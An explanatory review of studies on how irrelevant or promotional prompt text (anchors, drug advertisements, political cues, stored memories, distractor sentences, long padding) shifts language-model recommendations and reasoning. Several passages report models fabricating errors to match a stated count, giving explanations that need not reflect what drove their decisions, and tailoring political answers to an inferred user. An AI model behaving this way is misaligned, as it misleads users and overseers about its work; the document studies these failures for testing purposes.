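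Most older experiments had no relevant number for comparison. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) told six small models, including GPT-2 and Llama-2-7B, that a roulette wheel had landed on a certain number, then asked whether a percentage was above or below that number and what the percentage was. Higher numbers usually raised the average of the models' probability distributions over answers. The comparison question gives a listener some reason to think the number matters, as Grice's maxim would predict, so the effect is not purely a response to a roulette result.

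Simple remedies had little success in earlier models. *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that neither an instruction to ignore the number nor step-by-step reasoning reliably helped GPT-4 or GPT-4o. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) found a smaller effect in reasoning models, although no remedy removed it completely. Jhang's near-zero results for random numbers suggest that recent models have improved, but Jhang used different questions and anchors.

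Models can still follow a number closely when the prompt presents it as a fact. Yang (2026), in *Prompt Framing Distorts Count-Based Evaluation of LLM Error Detection*, asked six models to find the language errors in 123 passages and gave them an exact number of errors for each passage, which was sometimes two too high and sometimes two too low. Switching between the high and low numbers, a difference of four, changed the counts that the GPT and Claude models reported by 3.3 to 3.7 errors, but it changed the Gemini models' counts by only about 0.2. When GPT-4o was told that a passage with four errors had six, it correctly identified one and made up five others.

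If a prompt states how many errors a passage contains, that number is relevant, and a model that repeats it may simply be following the prompt. But the number gives almost no help in finding the errors. When Yang supplied the true count for 83 passages, a score based only on the number of errors rose by 0.22 on average, while a score for the actual corrections rose by only 0.04. A hospital that told a model how many drug interactions to expect, and then checked only whether it listed that many, would not know whether it had listed the right ones.

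### Asking for the right fact

A model also has to judge relevance when it decides what information to ask for. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave models incomplete records of 50 artificial patients. The model could diagnose the patient, request one more item from the record or pass the case to a doctor. Whenever Qwen3.8-27B requested an item, the researchers ran the case again with an item drawn at random from the same hidden part of the record.

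| Outcome over 105 pairs | Item the model chose | Random item |
|---|---|---|
| Made a diagnosis | 67.6% | 57.1% |
| Made a correct diagnosis | 43.8% | 38.1% |
| Share of its diagnoses that were correct | 64.8% | 66.7% |

The chosen items seem to have made the model more willing to diagnose, though this result is uncertain (p = .052). They didn't clearly make it more accurate. The rate of correct diagnoses was 5.7 percentage points higher with the chosen items, but the interval ran from −2.9 to 14.3, which is compatible with a useful benefit or none. In 24 pairs, the random draw picked the same item as the model. In the other 81, the chosen item led to a better outcome 16 times and a worse one 16 times, if passing the case to a doctor is ranked between a correct and an incorrect diagnosis.

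The random items came from the same patient's medical record, so many of them probably had some bearing on the diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares the model's choice with an arbitrary fact that may also be useful. Adding a third condition with an irrelevant item, such as the file number, would show whether receiving any answer at all makes the model more likely to give a diagnosis. Qwen's requests may not always reflect a need for a particular fact, since it asked for more information in half of the cases even when the entire record was visible.

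### What a model's own explanation can show

Asking the model which facts it used would be much easier, but its answer can't establish that a fact changed the recommendation. The answer can show that the model read the fact and gave it as a reason. One model in Aggarwal's study justified its commitment by stating that Bitcoin was "in a confirmed downtrend" and citing indicators from the panel, which came from another date. That explanation doesn't show whether the model would have declined without those indicators. GPT-5.4 committed in nearly every case regardless of the panel, so it could give an equally specific explanation citing numbers that made no difference to its decision.

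Explanations that follow a decision are especially weak evidence, because the model may be constructing a plausible reason for an answer it has already given. Reasoning written before the answer can affect it, but may leave out other things that also affected it. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* counts how often the anchor appears in the model's reasoning. This count is hard to interpret, since a model may mention an anchor to dismiss it, or be swayed by one it never mentions.

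Even a model's report of its own confidence can conflict with what it does. Aggarwal asked six open models about their predictive advantage, and in 89% of the cases where they committed, they reported almost none. Those reports were informative about the question but would have been a poor guide to the models' decisions.

The hospital can treat an explanation as a prediction and test it. To test an explanation that a patient's family situation played no part, staff can run the case many times with and without that line. A shift in the recommendations larger than both the noise floor and the paraphrase baseline would contradict the explanation. To test an explanation that a blood test was decisive, staff can replace the result with a normal one and see whether the recommendation changes. They should also try deleting facts that the explanation leaves out, because a reader would otherwise have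 no reason to suspect that those facts mattered.

Deleting facts one at a time can miss influences. If two findings each justify the same treatment, removing either one leaves the recommendation unchanged even though the model relied on both. The hospital would also need to test removing both together.

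## How advertisements, political cues and personal details shift advice

In real products, the extra text in a prompt is usually meaningful. It may be an advertisement, a hint about the user's politics or a fact that the assistant stored months ago. Such text is often slightly relevant to the question, so a change in the answer isn't necessarily a mistake.

### Drug advertisements

In November 2026 *The Lancet Digital Health* published a study by the physician-scientist Mahmud Omar and colleagues on whether drug advertisements change the treatments that models recommend. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes the design. Physicians wrote 33 clinical cases, and the researchers gave them to 12 models either alone or immediately after a real, clearly labelled drug advertisement. The patient's details and the treatment options stayed the same.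 Four experiments produced 258,559 replies.

The advertisement was a short factual summary of the product and its uses, marked as sponsored, with no instruction to choose the drug, according to AboutPharma's *IA e farmaci, come la pubblicità nel prompt orienta le raccomandazioni cliniche*. Each request started a new conversation. The researchers also varied the model's assigned role between doctor, virtual health assistant and customer service agent.

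The main experiment used 13 of the 33 cases, all about prescription drugs. The model had to recommend one of four named drugs, as HealthDay's *Advertising Influences Large Language Models' Drug Choices* (2026) explains. Advertising a drug raised the rate at which models chose it from 35.0% to 47.6%. The other 20 cases belonged to experiments with different results, although Shryock attributes these rates to all 33.

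The figures for each model come from Portfolio's *Észrevétlenül terelhetik a reklámok az AI gyógyszerajánlásait* (2026).

| Model | Chose the drug without the ad (%) | Chose it with the ad (%) | Shift in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 36.6 | 71.9 | +35.3 (23.7 to 46.7) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.4 | 64.5 | +32.1 (21.8 to 41.8) |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 38.6 | 60.7 | +22.2 (11.8 to 33.2) |
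| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.5 | 47.6 | +18.1 (6.5 to 31.1) |
| GPT-4.1 | 34.6 | 51.1 | +16.6 (6.8 to 27.5) |
| o4-mini | 36.2 | 45.5 | +9.3 (0.9 to 19.1) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 34.8 | 43.3 | +8.5 (1.2 to 17.7) |
| GPT-5 Mini | 36.2 | 43.8 | +7.6 (0.2 to 17.1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 31.9 | 35.7 | +3.8 (−7.5 to 13.7) |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.2 | 37.2 | +3.1 (−2.0 to 8.3) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.2 | 35.6 | −0.6 (−14.1 to 12.9) |
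| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.4 | 34.5 | −3.6 (−17.0 to 8.6) |
| All 12 | 35.0 | 47.6 | +12.7 (9.1 to 16.2) |

The overall average depends heavily on three Google models, which account for almost 60% of the total shift. The other nine models moved by 7.0 points on average. The researchers describe the differences between companies but did not investigate what in the models' development might have caused them. All the tests took place in February 2026, so they can't show how later models behave.

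Four of the intervals include zero, but that doesn't show that those four models are unaffected by advertisements. GPT-5.2's result is compatible with a rise of 8 points, which would matter to a hospital. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is about 26 points wide, a large width for an experiment with so many replies, probably because the advertisement's effect differed between the 13 cases. If so, the shifts would have to vary by more than 20 points from case to case, and the small average would hide some large changes. Some of these may have been away from the advertised drug, and avoiding a suitable drug because it was advertised is also an effect of the advertisement.

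### The largest reversals

In four combinations of model and case, adding the advertisement raised the rate at which the model chose the drug from 0% to 100%. One of these involved dapagliflozin, a diabetes drug that doctors also prescribe for heart failure.

Most of the 12.7-point average came from smaller changes than these four reversals. Twelve models and 13 cases make 156 combinations, so if each counts equally, the reversals contribute at most 2.6 points.

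A reversal from 0% to 100% may also occur when the model only slightly prefers one drug. If the program always takes the most probable token, a model that rates two drugs almost equally will name the same one in every run, and a slight shift in probability towards the other will change every reply. If the program draws tokens at random, the advertisement must have changed the probabilities a great deal. A hospital that sees such a reversal in its own tests can rerun the case with random sampling to see which explanation applies.

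### Unsupported and unsuitable treatments

Two other experiments tested whether advertisements could make models recommend something worse. In one, models chose between an advertised supplement with no scientific support and an evidence-based recommendation that involved no drug. They endorsed the supplement in 2.2% of replies without the advertisement and 1.6% with it. In the other, the advertised drug was a poor choice for the patient or one that doctors should avoid. For example, semaglutide or tirzepatide was advertised for a frail older person with diabetes, for whom a DPP-4 inhibitor, a milder type of drug, was the better option. Models chose such drugs only 0.7 percentage points more often with advertising, and the share of replies that followed clinical guidelines was 94.1% without advertising and 95.6% with it.

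Neither experiment excluded a small effect on supplements, so AboutPharma goes too far in describing the effect as nil. The supplement's observed rate fell with the advertisement, which is mildly reassuring, but an advertisement's effect is hard to detect when the model already strongly opposes a treatment. Judging by the pooled rates, the advertisement in the main experiment raised the log-odds of choosing the drug by about 0.5. The same increase would raise the supplement's rate from 2.2% to only about 3.7%. The medical allocation experiment had a similar pattern when one patient had a large medical advantage.

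The advertisement thus mattered most where several drugs were clinically acceptable, which makes its influence hard to detect with an ordinary accuracy test. In the main experiment, the share of replies consistent with guidelines rose by 3.6 points, so a hospital that checked only for medical errors might have concluded that advertising improved the model. A company could gain a large share of prescriptions without causing any answer that a medical examiner would mark as wrong, but as Portfolio points out, acceptable drugs can still differ in effectiveness, side effects and price.

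### What the models told the user

In the fourth experiment, the models had to explain their recommendations in free text. The researchers chose three models that had reacted differently in the main experiment (Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6) and collected 2,340 replies. The advertised drug gained 14.2 points on average. This exploratory follow-up used models already tested, so it does not independently confirm the main result.

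Of the 1,560 replies to prompts with an advertisement, 29.9% mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 56.0% of its replies, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 28.7% and GPT-4.1 in 5.2%. Models that mentioned the advertisement more often were not consistently better at resisting it. GPT-4.1 mentioned it least often, but in the main experiment its advice had shifted only about half as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash's. The models' stated confidence didn't help users detect the influence either, since it stayed close to the top of a three-point scale.

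When a model chose the advertised drug, its explanation contained 52.7% of the advertisement's claims on average, compared with 19.4% when it chose another drug. This gap doesn't by itself show that the models absorbed the marketing, because anybody who recommends a drug will mention what it treats and why it works, and a factual advertisement covers the same points. A fairer test would compare these explanations with those from models that chose the same drug without seeing the advertisement. If those contained, say, 45% of the claims, most of the overlap would be information that models give about the drug anyway.

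### Why an advertisement is a weaker null control than random text

Random text has no bearing on which drug suits a patient, so it shouldn't consistently push the model towards one drug. An advertisement could shift the advice for at least two legitimate reasons. One is that the product summary might contain information the model lacks, such as the drug's approval for this condition. This is unlikely for well-known drugs, because the model already has that information from training, and repeating it shouldn't change the advice. It is more plausible for a new drug.

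The other reason is that the advertisement was in the user's message. Grice's maxim of relation holds that speakers are expected to say relevant things, so a person who places an advertisement before a medical question may be interested in that drug. The label weakens this excuse because it indicates that a company paid for the text, and companies promote their drugs whether or not a given patient would benefit. A doctor whose patient brought in an advertisement might still reasonably discuss that drug first, but recommending it more often would be harder to justify.

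An advertisement has one advantage over random text as a test because it favours a particular option. If extra text merely disrupted the model's reasoning, the rate at which it chose each of the four drugs would tend to move towards 25%, so the advertised drug should have fallen from its starting rate of 35%. Its rate rose instead, so the main cause was something about the drug's appearance in the text, not greater length or general confusion.

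The experiment can't determine what that was, because the comparison condition contained no added text. As Portfolio notes, the researchers did not test the same product summary without its label. If the unlabelled summary had the same effect, the models would be responding to the product information and ignoring the advertising label. If it had a larger effect, the models would be discounting advertisements, but not enough. Two more conditions would help. One would mention the drug's name without making any claims about it, to test whether repetition is enough. The other would add equally favourable summaries of all four drugs, so that the added information gave none of them an advantage.

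The distinction matters less to an operator than to a researcher. A hospital does not want its recommendations to depend on who bought advertising, even if the change has an understandable reason. The researchers advise developers and health systems to run the same cases with and without promotional content, to tell users when a model's prompt includes advertising, and to keep promotional material separate from clinical advice.

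The study did not test complete consumer chatbots or advertisements displayed in a separate banner, and it did not measure what doctors prescribed. OpenAI began piloting advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, but the results apply only where an advertisement's text reaches the model. The researchers point out that this can happen without any advertising deal, through web pages that a search retrieves or background text that an application adds.

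### Political opinions

Testers can compare drug recommendations with medical guidelines. Political questions often have no agreed right answer, and so no warranted probability for the model to match, but testers can still require that unrelated text not change the model's position.

D'Avenia and Basile (2025), in *Quantifying the Influence of Irrelevant Contexts on Political Opinions Produced by LLMs*, used the Political Compass Test, a questionnaire of 62 propositions that places people on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. They had models respond to the propositions in open text, with and without additional context, and analysed the differences statistically. Even seemingly unrelated contexts consistently shifted the responses in predictable directions.

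If added text shifts a model's answers in a predictable direction, random sampling is an unlikely explanation, but this does not show that the text's meaning caused the shift. A single passage may have a repeatable effect because of its length, tone or a few particular words. To conclude, for example, that texts about sport move a model to the left, a tester would need many texts about sport and an equal number about something else. The tester would also need a paraphrase baseline, as the gender edits in MedPerturb did.

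Open text is closer to what users see than a forced choice is, but somebody has to decide which stance each reply expresses. If added context makes replies longer or more cautious, the recorded stance may change even though the model makes the same argument.

The questionnaire's total score can mislead too. Suppose that each answer counts from −2 (furthest left) to +2 (furthest right), and that agreement is the right-wing answer for 40 of the 62 propositions and the left-wing answer for the other 22. If an irrelevant text makes the model one point more agreeable on every proposition, its average score moves to the right by

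(40 − 22) ÷ 62 ≈ 0.29

This would look like a political shift, even though the model had only become more likely to agree. A tester can distinguish the two by reporting agreement with left-wing and right-wing propositions separately. A real move to the right would lower agreement with the left-wing propositions, while a general tendency to agree would raise it.

*A Detailed Factor Analysis for the Political Compass Test* (Kamal, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) gives further reason to doubt that the questionnaire measures a stable opinion. Settings such as the amount of randomness hardly affected the scores, but the phrasing of the prompt and additional training did. Training on political text and training on neutral text did not produce different shifts. Without the neutral text as a control, one might have attributed the whole shift to the political content.

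Kamal and colleagues say that people, unlike the models, do not change their answers when the framing changes or after reading neutral material such as mathematical formulae. The claim about formulae is plausible, but the one about framing overstates how consistent people are, since pollsters have long known that the wording of a question affects the answers. People are therefore sensitive to wording too, but the models' sensitivity still means that a score from one prompt is a poor summary of a model's politics.

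### When the model infers who is asking

A prompt can carry a political cue without any political text, because the model may infer who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tests this on six frontier models. Sycophancy here means shifting an answer to suit the user. The experiment first repeats three established tests with their usual prompts: the 62 Political Compass propositions, 25 questions from the Pew Research Center's political typology and 1,540 questions from Pew's regular opinion surveys. It then keeps the policy content fixed and changes only who is asking.

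Earlier audits generally placed models to the left of the public. The study argues that this result may come partly from the model's guess about who is asking. If a model infers from a bare questionnaire that an academic researcher is asking, and adjusts its answers to suit one, the audit records that adjustment along with any opinion the model would otherwise express.

This complicates the baseline, because even a prompt with nothing added contains cues about its author in its format and vocabulary. Suppose a model agrees with a proposition 70% of the time by default, 72% when the user identifies as progressive and 40% when the user identifies as conservative. By default, the model may already be answering as if the user were progressive, which would make it seem to accommodate only conservatives when measured from the default. Comparing the two stated identities directly gives a difference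 of 32 points, which doesn't depend on how the model answers by default.

Whether a person's political identity is relevant depends on the request. Their party has no bearing on whether a tax raised more money than the government expected, but it may legitimately affect which arguments an assistant explains first if they want to understand the other side. A test should therefore score factual claims separately from emphasis.

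### Stored personal details

Some assistants extract short statements about the user from earlier conversations, such as "The user is a vegetarian", and save them. When a new request arrives, the software adds all or some of these statements to the prompt. To choose among them, it commonly converts the request and each statement into a list of numbers, called a vector, and picks the statements whose vectors point in the direction closest to the request's. If it is set to pick five statements, it picks five even when none is useful. The user normally sees only the reply, not the statements added to the prompt.

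Stored facts are harder to classify than odd file numbers because most of them matter for some requests. The benchmark by Feng, Gan and colleagues, the source of the sleep-audio example, has three classes for a stored preference: the assistant should ignore it, let it support the answer or let it dominate the answer. A taste for strongly rhythmic music should be ignored when the user wants to fall asleep. It could support a recommendation for a party, where the other guests' tastes also count, and it could dominate when the user wants music for a solo run.

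The middle category, between relevant and irrelevant, is useful because an assistant can give a real preference too much weight, for example by suggesting only techno for a party because the user likes it. A test that only checks whether the preference changed the answer would count that as a success. The tester has to decide in advance how large a change is reasonable, or at least which other considerations must remain in the answer.

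A reply can also be needlessly personal without giving different advice. For example, an assistant might give the right steps for resetting a router but compare each one to the user's hobby of rock climbing. A test that only checks whether the advice changed would miss this, so testers need to count unnecessary mentions of stored facts separately.

Ignoring a relevant personal detail, such as a drug allergy, can be more dangerous than mentioning an irrelevant one, such as an interest in rock climbing. Even a detail that seems irrelevant may matter. For example, a stored note that a user is vegetarian is relevant to a choice between two medicines if one of them comes in gelatine capsules. A developer who rewards a model only for avoiding unnecessary personal references will make it more likely to leave out details that matter.

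Asking different questions with the same stored fact can reveal whether a model ignores the fact when it is relevant or uses it when it is not. A penicillin allergy should change the answer to "What can I take for this infection?" but not the answer to "How should I store my tablets?" Selectivity weights both errors equally, so the results should report missed allergies separately.

Reading thousands of such replies by hand is impractical, so developers often have another model judge whether a reply used the memory appropriately. That judge needs the stored facts in its own prompt, where they may sway it too. It may also approve replies because they sound attentive. To detect these errors, developers have to compare its verdicts with people's, preferably the users' own, since an outsider can't always tell whether a personal reference was welcome.

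Overall agreement with people can make a judge seem better than it is. Suppose 10% of replies misuse a stored fact, and the judge detects 80% of these and clears 80% of the rest. Out of 1,000 replies, it will flag 80 of the 100 bad ones and 180 of the 900 good ones. Fewer than a third of its flags will be correct, although it agrees with people 80% of the time. A judge that approved every reply would agree with them 90% of the time and detect nothing. If a developer then trained the assistant to avoid whatever the first judge flagged, the assistant would mostly learn to stop using facts it had used properly.

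## How irrelevant text affects problem solving

An arithmetic problem has one right answer, so a tester who adds irrelevant text to it can tell whether a change in the model's answer is for better or worse. A change in a model's drug recommendation may be neither, because several drugs can be acceptable.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* introduced a test of this kind, called GSM-IC, in 2023. One of its problems states that Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, and asks how old Jessica is now. The answer is 24. The researchers added a sentence saying that Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica twenty years ago, which has no bearing on the question. They did the same for 100 school problems, using many different sentences for each. Some sentences stayed on the problem's topic, while others changed the subject,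 for example to someone's shoe size. Some mentioned a relative or neighbour of a character in the problem, and others mentioned a stranger. The numbers they contained were either close to those in the problem or far from them.

The main model was OpenAI's Codex, prompted with one worked example that showed step-by-step reasoning. It solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of the versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved only six of the 100 problems every time, regardless of which sentence was added.

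The 23-point drop probably overstates the harm. The researchers chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods could solve in the original wording, and the same prompt solved only about 60% of a more general sample. If a model only just solves a problem, any edit may make it fail, and GSM-IC had no paraphrase baseline to measure how often this happens.

Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy to 77.8%, which recovered about a quarter of the loss. Taking the majority answer from 20 replies, without that instruction, raised it to 88.1%. Codex and the GPT-3.5 model that the researchers also tested are long superseded, so these figures are no guide to current systems. However, the weakness persisted for a while in later models. *Exploring LLM Reasoning Through Controlled Prompt Variations* (2025) describes a 2024 test, GSM-Plus, in which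 useless sentences on the problem's topic also lowered the scores of larger models.

### Problems built as graphs

To control how many distractors a problem contains, *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses a program that first draws a graph, in which each point is a quantity and an arrow shows that one quantity is needed to calculate another. In the paper's example, the Arts Campus has 3 T&T supermarkets, the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that (4), and the Arts Campus has four times as many meat markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets (16). To keep numbers small, the benchmark uses only the remainder after dividing by 5, so 16 becomes 1.

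The program then adds distractors, such as a number of seafood supermarkets equal to the sum of the other three quantities. Distractors may depend on the quantities in the solution but never affect them, so the answer stays the same. Finally, the program turns the graph into sentences and shuffles them. Because it has the correct path, it can also check every line of a model's solution.

For problems with five steps, Grok-3-Beta got every step right in 43% of cases with one distractor and 19% with fifteen. GPT-4.1 fell from 26% to 2%. Final-answer accuracy fell less, perhaps partly because a guess among the five possible answers is right one time in five. The check on the steps is strict, since a solution fails if it calculates a quantity the question doesn't need, even when the answer is correct. An operator who uses only the answer would therefore see less harm than these figures suggest.

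The researchers also report that errors grow roughly as a power of the number of distractors, m:

error rate ≈ c × m^δ

For Grok-3-Beta, they estimate the exponent δ at 0.11 for two-step problems and 0.49 for five-step ones, and conclude that distractors do more harm when a problem needs more steps. But 0.49 doesn't fit the reported results. It would make the error rate with fifteen distractors 3.8 times the rate with one, which would exceed 100% because the rate with one is already 57%. The reported rise from 57% to 81% corresponds to a δ of about 0.13. The conclusion may still be right, but this formula is weak support for it.

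Training on problems with distractors helped a small model considerably. After training on 30,000 problems without distractors, Llama 3.2 1B got every step right in 82% of new problems without distractors and 36% of those with them. After training on heavily distracting problems, the figures were 82% and 78%. The benefit was smaller for problems longer than any in the training set, where accuracy with distractors rose only from 13% to 19%.

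### Long prompts

Adding distractors also makes a prompt longer. *TestHallVQA* (Yu and Zhang, 2026), for example, adds unneeded exam pages to questions about images. Lower accuracy could therefore come from length alone, or from a failure to find the relevant facts in so much text.

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* tries to rule out the second explanation. The researchers put a problem's facts first, then up to 30,000 tokens of essays, then the question. When asked to copy out the facts and the question, Llama 3.1 8B did so without error for 970 of 1,000 exam questions. Yet its accuracy in answering those questions dropped by 24.2%. The model could evidently still find the facts, but it used them less well.

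Larger models lost less accuracy. With 30,000 tokens of blank space instead of essays, GPT-4o scored 7 points lower on school arithmetic and 1 point lower on general knowledge, while Gemini 2.0 scored about 6 points higher on the arithmetic. Liu's comparison showed that blank space is a poor substitute for ordinary text, so these results may not apply to long documents. The models are also old, and they didn't produce the long reasoning that newer models do before answering.

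### Shorter reasoning

Irrelevant text can make newer models reason less. In *Reasoning Shift*, Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) placed 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, labelled as old data, before 400 olympiad mathematics problems and a set of graduate-level science questions. They compared each model's accuracy and number of reasoning tokens with those for the same questions without the plays.

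| Model | Maths accuracy, alone → with plays (%) | Change in maths reasoning | Science accuracy, alone → with plays (%) | Change in science reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 73.8 → 64.0 | −51% | 78.3 → 57.6 | −66% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.5 → 67.8 | −43% | 85.1 → 82.1 | −44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 72.7 → 67.0 | −32% | 84.1 → 82.6 | −44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 74.8 → 70.8 | −21% | 81.6 → 78.0 | −31% |
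| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 82.8 → 80.3 | −14% | 89.6 → 89.6 | −16% |

In mathematics, the models whose reasoning shrank most also lost the most accuracy, but five models are too few to establish a pattern, and the smallest differences could be chance. On programming tasks, Qwen3.5-27B and gpt-oss-120b lost only one or two points, although their reasoning was about a quarter to a third shorter. In a separate experiment with 50 runs per problem, accuracy fell mostly on problems that were already fairly hard for the model.

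The models mainly did less checking. On easier mathematics problems, Qwen3-32B reached its first candidate answer after 797 tokens without the plays in the prompt and 698 with them, while the reasoning after that point shrank by 36%.

To test whether the irrelevant text was responsible, Rodionov and colleagues took reasoning that was almost complete, deleted the last 64 tokens and had the model continue from there. The model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases when the prompt had no irrelevant text, and in 46% when it included 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. With the Shakespeare, it also used words such as "wait" and "alternatively" less often. The reasoning up to that point was identical, so the added text must have made the model more likely to stop. When the researchers asked the model to rate its confidence at that same point, the irrelevant text raised the share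 of top ratings from 41% to 85%.

The plays had these effects even though the model did not treat them as part of the problem. Qwen3-32B's reasoning seldom mentioned them, and when it did, it labelled them irrelevant and returned to the mathematics. As with the market data in Aggarwal's study, information could still affect a model that had correctly labelled it useless.

### How much does less checking explain?

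If the models lost accuracy only because they checked their work less, making them check it should restore that accuracy. To test this, Rodionov and colleagues took olympiad solutions that two models had written with the plays in the prompt, and added a sentence to the end of the reasoning telling the model to check everything again. They ran the test both with the plays still in the prompt and with them removed.

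Gemma's accuracy rose from 67.0% to 68.3% with the plays and 71.8% without them, close to the 72.7% it scored on the problems alone. Qwen3.5-27B improved only from 67.8% to 68.5% with the plays and 69.3% without them, well short of the 74.5% it scored on the problems alone. Another look without the plays recovered most of Gemma's loss but little of Qwen's. Some of Qwen's errors may have come earlier in the reasoning, and a model that has already taken a wrong approach may confirm it.

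A training experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers further trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model on examples with irrelevant text. Adding 32,000 tokens of Shakespeare then only slightly shortened the model's reasoning, but still lowered its accuracy from 96.1% to 93.8%. Before the training, accuracy had fallen from 94.5% to 91.4%. Restoring the length of the reasoning thus removed only a small part of the loss in accuracy.

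Shorter reasoning doesn't always make a model much less accurate. When an unrelated problem and its solution came before a science question, Gemini's reasoning shrank by 74%, the largest reduction in the study, but its accuracy fell only from 89.6% to 88.7%. Much of its usual checking on those questions may have been unnecessary. The length of a model's reasoning is a useful warning sign for operators, but it can't replace testing the answers.

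Asking for maximum effort in the prompt didn't prevent the shortening either. gpt-oss-120b wrote more, but the plays still cut its reasoning by 51%. Its accuracy with the plays was 61.8%, slightly lower than with the standard prompt, though Qwen and Gemma gained 3 to 4 points in accuracy.

This matters for agents, models that carry out long tasks with tools. Their prompts fill up with documentation, old results and abandoned attempts, most of which are irrelevant to the next step. The experiments imitate that situation with single prompts and artificial conversations, so they don't show how an agent behaves. An agent that can run its code or look something up again might catch errors that a model with one chance to answer would miss. Four of the five models tested are open and the fifth is a fast version of Gemini, so stronger systems may be less affected.

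### Scenery in legal questions

People who go to court without a lawyer often bury the important facts in a long story. Lou and Shin (2026), in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering*, argue that legal tests for AI don't account for this, because lawyers have already removed the irrelevant details from the questions. Good scores on these tests therefore don't show that a model can help someone who writes their own account.

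One experiment added sentences describing beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice questions from law exams. In one version, 10 or 30 of these sentences came before the question and the same number came after it. In the other, two came between consecutive sentences of the question and between the answer choices. The added sentences contained no numbers, instructions or legal terms, so a model was unlikely to mistake them for facts of the case.

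Accuracy generally fell for the three models, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-4o-mini, and their ranking changed. Lou and Shin present this as a starting point for discussion and draw no firm conclusions. With 100 questions, the standard error of a score near 50% is 5 points, so two models could easily change places by chance. The version with scenery around the question also had no line breaks, so that the layout wouldn't reveal where the question began. That may have made the answer choices harder to tell apart. Removing the line breaks without adding scenery would show how much of the fall was due to the layout.

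Scenery is also easier to ignore than the details a real client might include. A tenant facing eviction may describe a quarrel with a neighbour, which sounds relevant to the case and sometimes is relevant. The researchers expect such details to do more harm but didn't test any.

### Length, position, similarity and competition

Irrelevant text could impair problem solving because of its length, its position in the prompt, its similarity to the problem, or a competing answer or number it contains. Most experiments change several of these factors at once.

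The effect of length doesn't depend much on the subject of the irrelevant text. When Rodionov and colleagues replaced Shakespeare with mathematical lemmas and their proofs, gpt-oss-120b's score went from 64.0% to 63.5%, and Qwen3.5-27B's from 67.8% to 68.0%. Longer passages also shortened the reasoning more. A few hundred tokens cut Qwen's reasoning by 18%, and much longer passages cut it by about half. But even ten tokens of pseudo-words caused measurable instability in the answers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment.

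The evidence on position is mixed. Older models tended to use facts best when they came at the beginning or end of a long prompt, according to a 2024 study that Lou and Shin cite. But Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B lost up to 20 and 17 points, respectively, when 30,000 blank tokens came first, even with the facts placed directly before the question. In Kukreja and colleagues' short factual sentences, a distractor did about as much damage wherever it appeared.

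Position matters much more when the added text interrupts the problem or comes where the answer should begin. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, inserted rows of slashes into mathematics problems. One model's accuracy was 72.4% without the slashes and 75.0% with them between the general instructions and the problem. Accuracy fell to 51.2% with the slashes at a random point, and to zero with them at the end, where the model kept writing slashes.

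In GSM-IC, irrelevant sentences seem to do more harm when they resemble the problem. Codex scored 63.1% with on-topic sentences and 80.7% with off-topic ones. Names of people connected with the characters also did somewhat more harm than unfamiliar names (68.3% against 76.6%). This looks inconsistent with the results for the lemmas, which shared a subject with the problems but did no more harm than Shakespeare.

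The difference may depend on whether the irrelevant text competes with the information needed to solve the problem. In one GSM-IC problem, Maria uses a bar of soap every two months and each bar costs $8, so a year's supply costs $48. The added sentence says that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every ten months. One reply said that Maria buys soap every ten months and gave an answer of $960. The added number was of the right kind, since it was also about how often someone buys toiletries, and it concerned a person linked to Maria. A lemma about triangles rarely contains a number that fits so easily into another problem. Liu's hidden codes showed the same effect more directly, because accuracy fell sharply only when another sentence stated a different code for the river.

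GSM-IC still doesn't fully separate the effects of similarity and competition, because most of its sentences, on-topic or not, contain a number. An on-topic sentence without a number, such as one saying that the neighbour prefers another brand, would help separate the two. If it did as much harm as the sentence about ten months, a competing number would not be the main cause.

### Unrelated text that raises scores

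Putting slashes between the instructions and the problem raised scores in all six models that Shi, Wan and colleagues tested. The gains were between 0.3 and 2.6 points on a set of 500 mathematics problems, averaged over five runs. The largest gain was 5.2 points on a harder competition with only 30 problems, which amounts to one or two more correct answers.

These gains depended on unpredictable details. Using question marks instead of slashes reduced one model's accuracy from 63.6% to 58.2%, and accuracy fell sharply when the row of slashes became too long. The comparison of slashes with question marks also used whichever length scored best, which makes it more likely that a gain is due to chance. This evidence is too weak to justify adding slashes to a hospital's prompts.

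In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) searched systematically for unrelated text that helps. They had a model write 24 sets of instructions built around themes such as personas and rituals, and banned words related to the task. A program tried these sets on practice questions, had the model rewrite the best five, and repeated this for three rounds. The researchers then tested the best set on new questions.

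Across seven question sets, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% with the winning prompts and 60.1% with the best of seven standard reasoning prompts. For a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model, the averages were 57.8% and 49.4%. Two models of about a billion parameters did no better with the winning prompts than with the best standard prompt.

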